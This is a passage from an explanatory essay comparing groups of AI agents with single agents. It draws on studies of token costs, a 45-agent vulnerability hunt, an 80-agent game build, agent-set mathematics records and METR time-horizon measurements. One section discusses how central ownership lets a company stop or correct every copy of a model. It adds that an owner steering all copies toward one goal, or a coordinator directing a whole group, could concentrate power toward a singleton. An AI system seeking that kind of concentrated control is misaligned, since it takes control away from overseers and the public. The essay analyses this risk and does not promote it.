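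It is harder to say how large a group should be. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends treating agents like staff in a growing firm and asking what one more would add and cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in a test of building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. But the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising as groups grew. Dividing the same work among more agents reduces each agent's share even when it saves nothing overall.

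### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Larger groups have done well at searching for software flaws, a task that is easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents each had their own virtual machine and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents on the same model, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21.

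The group used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents, 27 million against 6.5 million, and searched a wider area. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. By a rough count, the group found about five flaws per million tokens there and the independent agents about three, so cooperation may have helped somewhat, but it did not multiply the yield by twelve.

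Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. This suggests using both methods. The cooperating agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

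Both sides of this comparison used many agents, so it measures the value of letting agents cooperate. It provides little evidence about whether many weaker agents could match one stronger agent.

### Eighty agents building a game

In Anthropic's second test, each agent's work depended on what others had done. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on a web page. Some groups organised themselves, some were given set teams such as programmers and play testers, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed people could follow, and their controls were baffling.

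How the groups failed to coordinate depended on the model. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so their changes rarely conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on one another's files and got most of their changes accepted.

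Newer general models can thus also work better in groups, so progress in single models does not necessarily weaken the case for groups. But Anthropic does not report how a single agent would have done with the same task and budget. It might have built a better game or an equally bad one, since the group's difficulty may have been poor taste as much as poor coordination.

### A public record of failed attempts

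The most impressive results from open exchange come from EinsteinArena, a website where people's agents compete on unsolved mathematical problems. Anyone's agent can see the best solutions so far, run the scoring program, and discuss what has failed. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the site set 11 records between its launch on 19 March 2026 and May.

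One record concerned the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. Nobody knows the maximum in eleven dimensions, and the best known arrangement had 593 balls. Agents on the site tried to fit 594. One agent, CHRONOS, reduced the overlap in an early arrangement but came nowhere near removing it. Another posted a very different arrangement with much less overlap. A third, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement and replaced the scoring formula with one easier to minimise. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between balls were almost whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution.

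The organisers then had agents extend this result, and the same method soon reached 600 balls. An agent analysed these arrangements and found that they shared a core of 496 balls, which led to an arrangement of 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) notes that the Station, another environment with many agents, later also produced exact arrangements of 604.

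Bianchi and colleagues credit the largest gains to interaction between agents. The way agents reached 594 supports this, since KawaiiCorgi built directly on another competitor's work. But ten of the eleven extra balls came in the stage that the organisers directed, and nobody tested a single agent with the same computing budget. Several of the other records are tiny improvements, such as a change in the seventh decimal place, and a separate system, SimpleTES, has since beaten one of them.

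These problems suit open exchange because a program can check every answer. But the organisers repeatedly had to strengthen their checks against invalid solutions, and for the kissing number they eventually calculated to 80 digits. Bianchi and colleagues say they have not established whether the design would work in fields such as computational biology. A group that shares a record of business advice would have no quick way to stop bad advice from spreading.

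### How much one agent can do alone

Tomašev and colleagues support their forecast with a measurement of single agents, writing in December 2025 that most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours. This figure is a *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measures time horizons mainly on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

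The premise soon became outdated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An agent that can work through a long task has less need for other agents to make up for limited endurance.

Groups also tend to do worst on tasks of this kind. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A rising time horizon therefore weakens the case for using groups on sequential work, but not the case for using 45 agents to search 15 projects.

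Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than the later rise from about two hours to sixteen, where difficulty increases more steadily with task length.

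METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

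Figures from real work are also much lower than those from benchmarks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Extrapolating from the October figures, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. That horizon is roughly consistent with the premise of less than three hours.

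Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do, and that the gap is growing. However, the two measures count hours slightly differently, because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than staff who already know it. OpenAI's success rates for the longer assignments nearly tripled in seven months, so even the less favourable measure gives no reason to expect single agents to stay at this level for long.

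### Many copies, few owners

Most groups of agents today consist of many copies of a few general models, which a few companies develop and often run. They are neither teams of varied specialists nor single systems. They keep some of the benefits claimed for distributed designs, since copies can work in parallel and use local information, and their owners can give each one only the access it needs. But copies share errors, so they are poor checks on one another.

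Many agents distribute control much less than their number suggests if most of them run on a few companies' models. Suppose 10,000 agents serve 500 businesses, and 60% of the agents run on one company's model, 30% on a second company's and 10% on a third's. Economists measure market concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' shares. Here the sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and dividing 1 by it gives about 2.2, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers. A faulty update by the largest supplier could change 6,000 agents overnight.

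The tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues provide a small example of this control. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so the researchers could not test it on two of their six kinds of task. A business that depended on a withdrawn model would have to move all its agents to another model, however carefully it had divided work among them.

Central control can also make agents safer. A company that runs all the copies of a model can correct a dangerous fault in every copy, or stop them all, without finding each customer. If anyone can download a model, users can keep a version they trust, but nobody can recall a dangerous one. Many copies under one owner are easier to stop than independent agents, as long as the owner notices the danger and wants to stop them. Central control offers little protection from the owner's mistakes or ambitions. An owner who directed all the copies towards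 one goal could come closer to becoming the singleton that Bostrom described.

Copies could make such direction easier. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every member of a group directly, without the layers of managers that a large human organisation needs. They present this as an advantage of groups, but it also removes a practical limit on how much one coordinator can control.

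The leading companies may also keep their best models to themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including models that Anthropic had not released. If a company progressed twice as fast as the makers of specialists, its lead would grow each year by as much as they achieve in a year. Specialists built on released models would partly catch up each time a new model came out, and rival laboratories may be speeding up too. The 1.9 estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, and METR found that human researchers remained in control of the work.

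### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a test that compares the strongest single agent with a large group of varied specialists on the same total budget. Experimenters could give the same budget to each of four setups: one agent, independent copies of it, copies that communicate, and specialists from several developers. The tasks should include some that divide easily and some that do not. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the specialists' advantage lasts. The budget should include the cost of checking the results, because a group that finds more flaws may also produce more false alarms.

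It is also unclear whether specialists will stay enough cheaper than general models to justify separate agents. If the price of general models falls quickly, even a reliable specialist may not save enough. Privacy rules or a need for independent checks could still keep several agents in use where one would be cheaper, but only if someone requires the extra agents or is willing to pay for them.

Judgement may be the hardest thing to compare between a single agent and a group. An agent that chooses research directions badly might benefit from others that question its choices, or the whole group might agree on the same bad direction. The records on EinsteinArena do not show which is more likely, because a program decides which answer is best. The games might have been more informative if Anthropic had also asked a single agent to build one.
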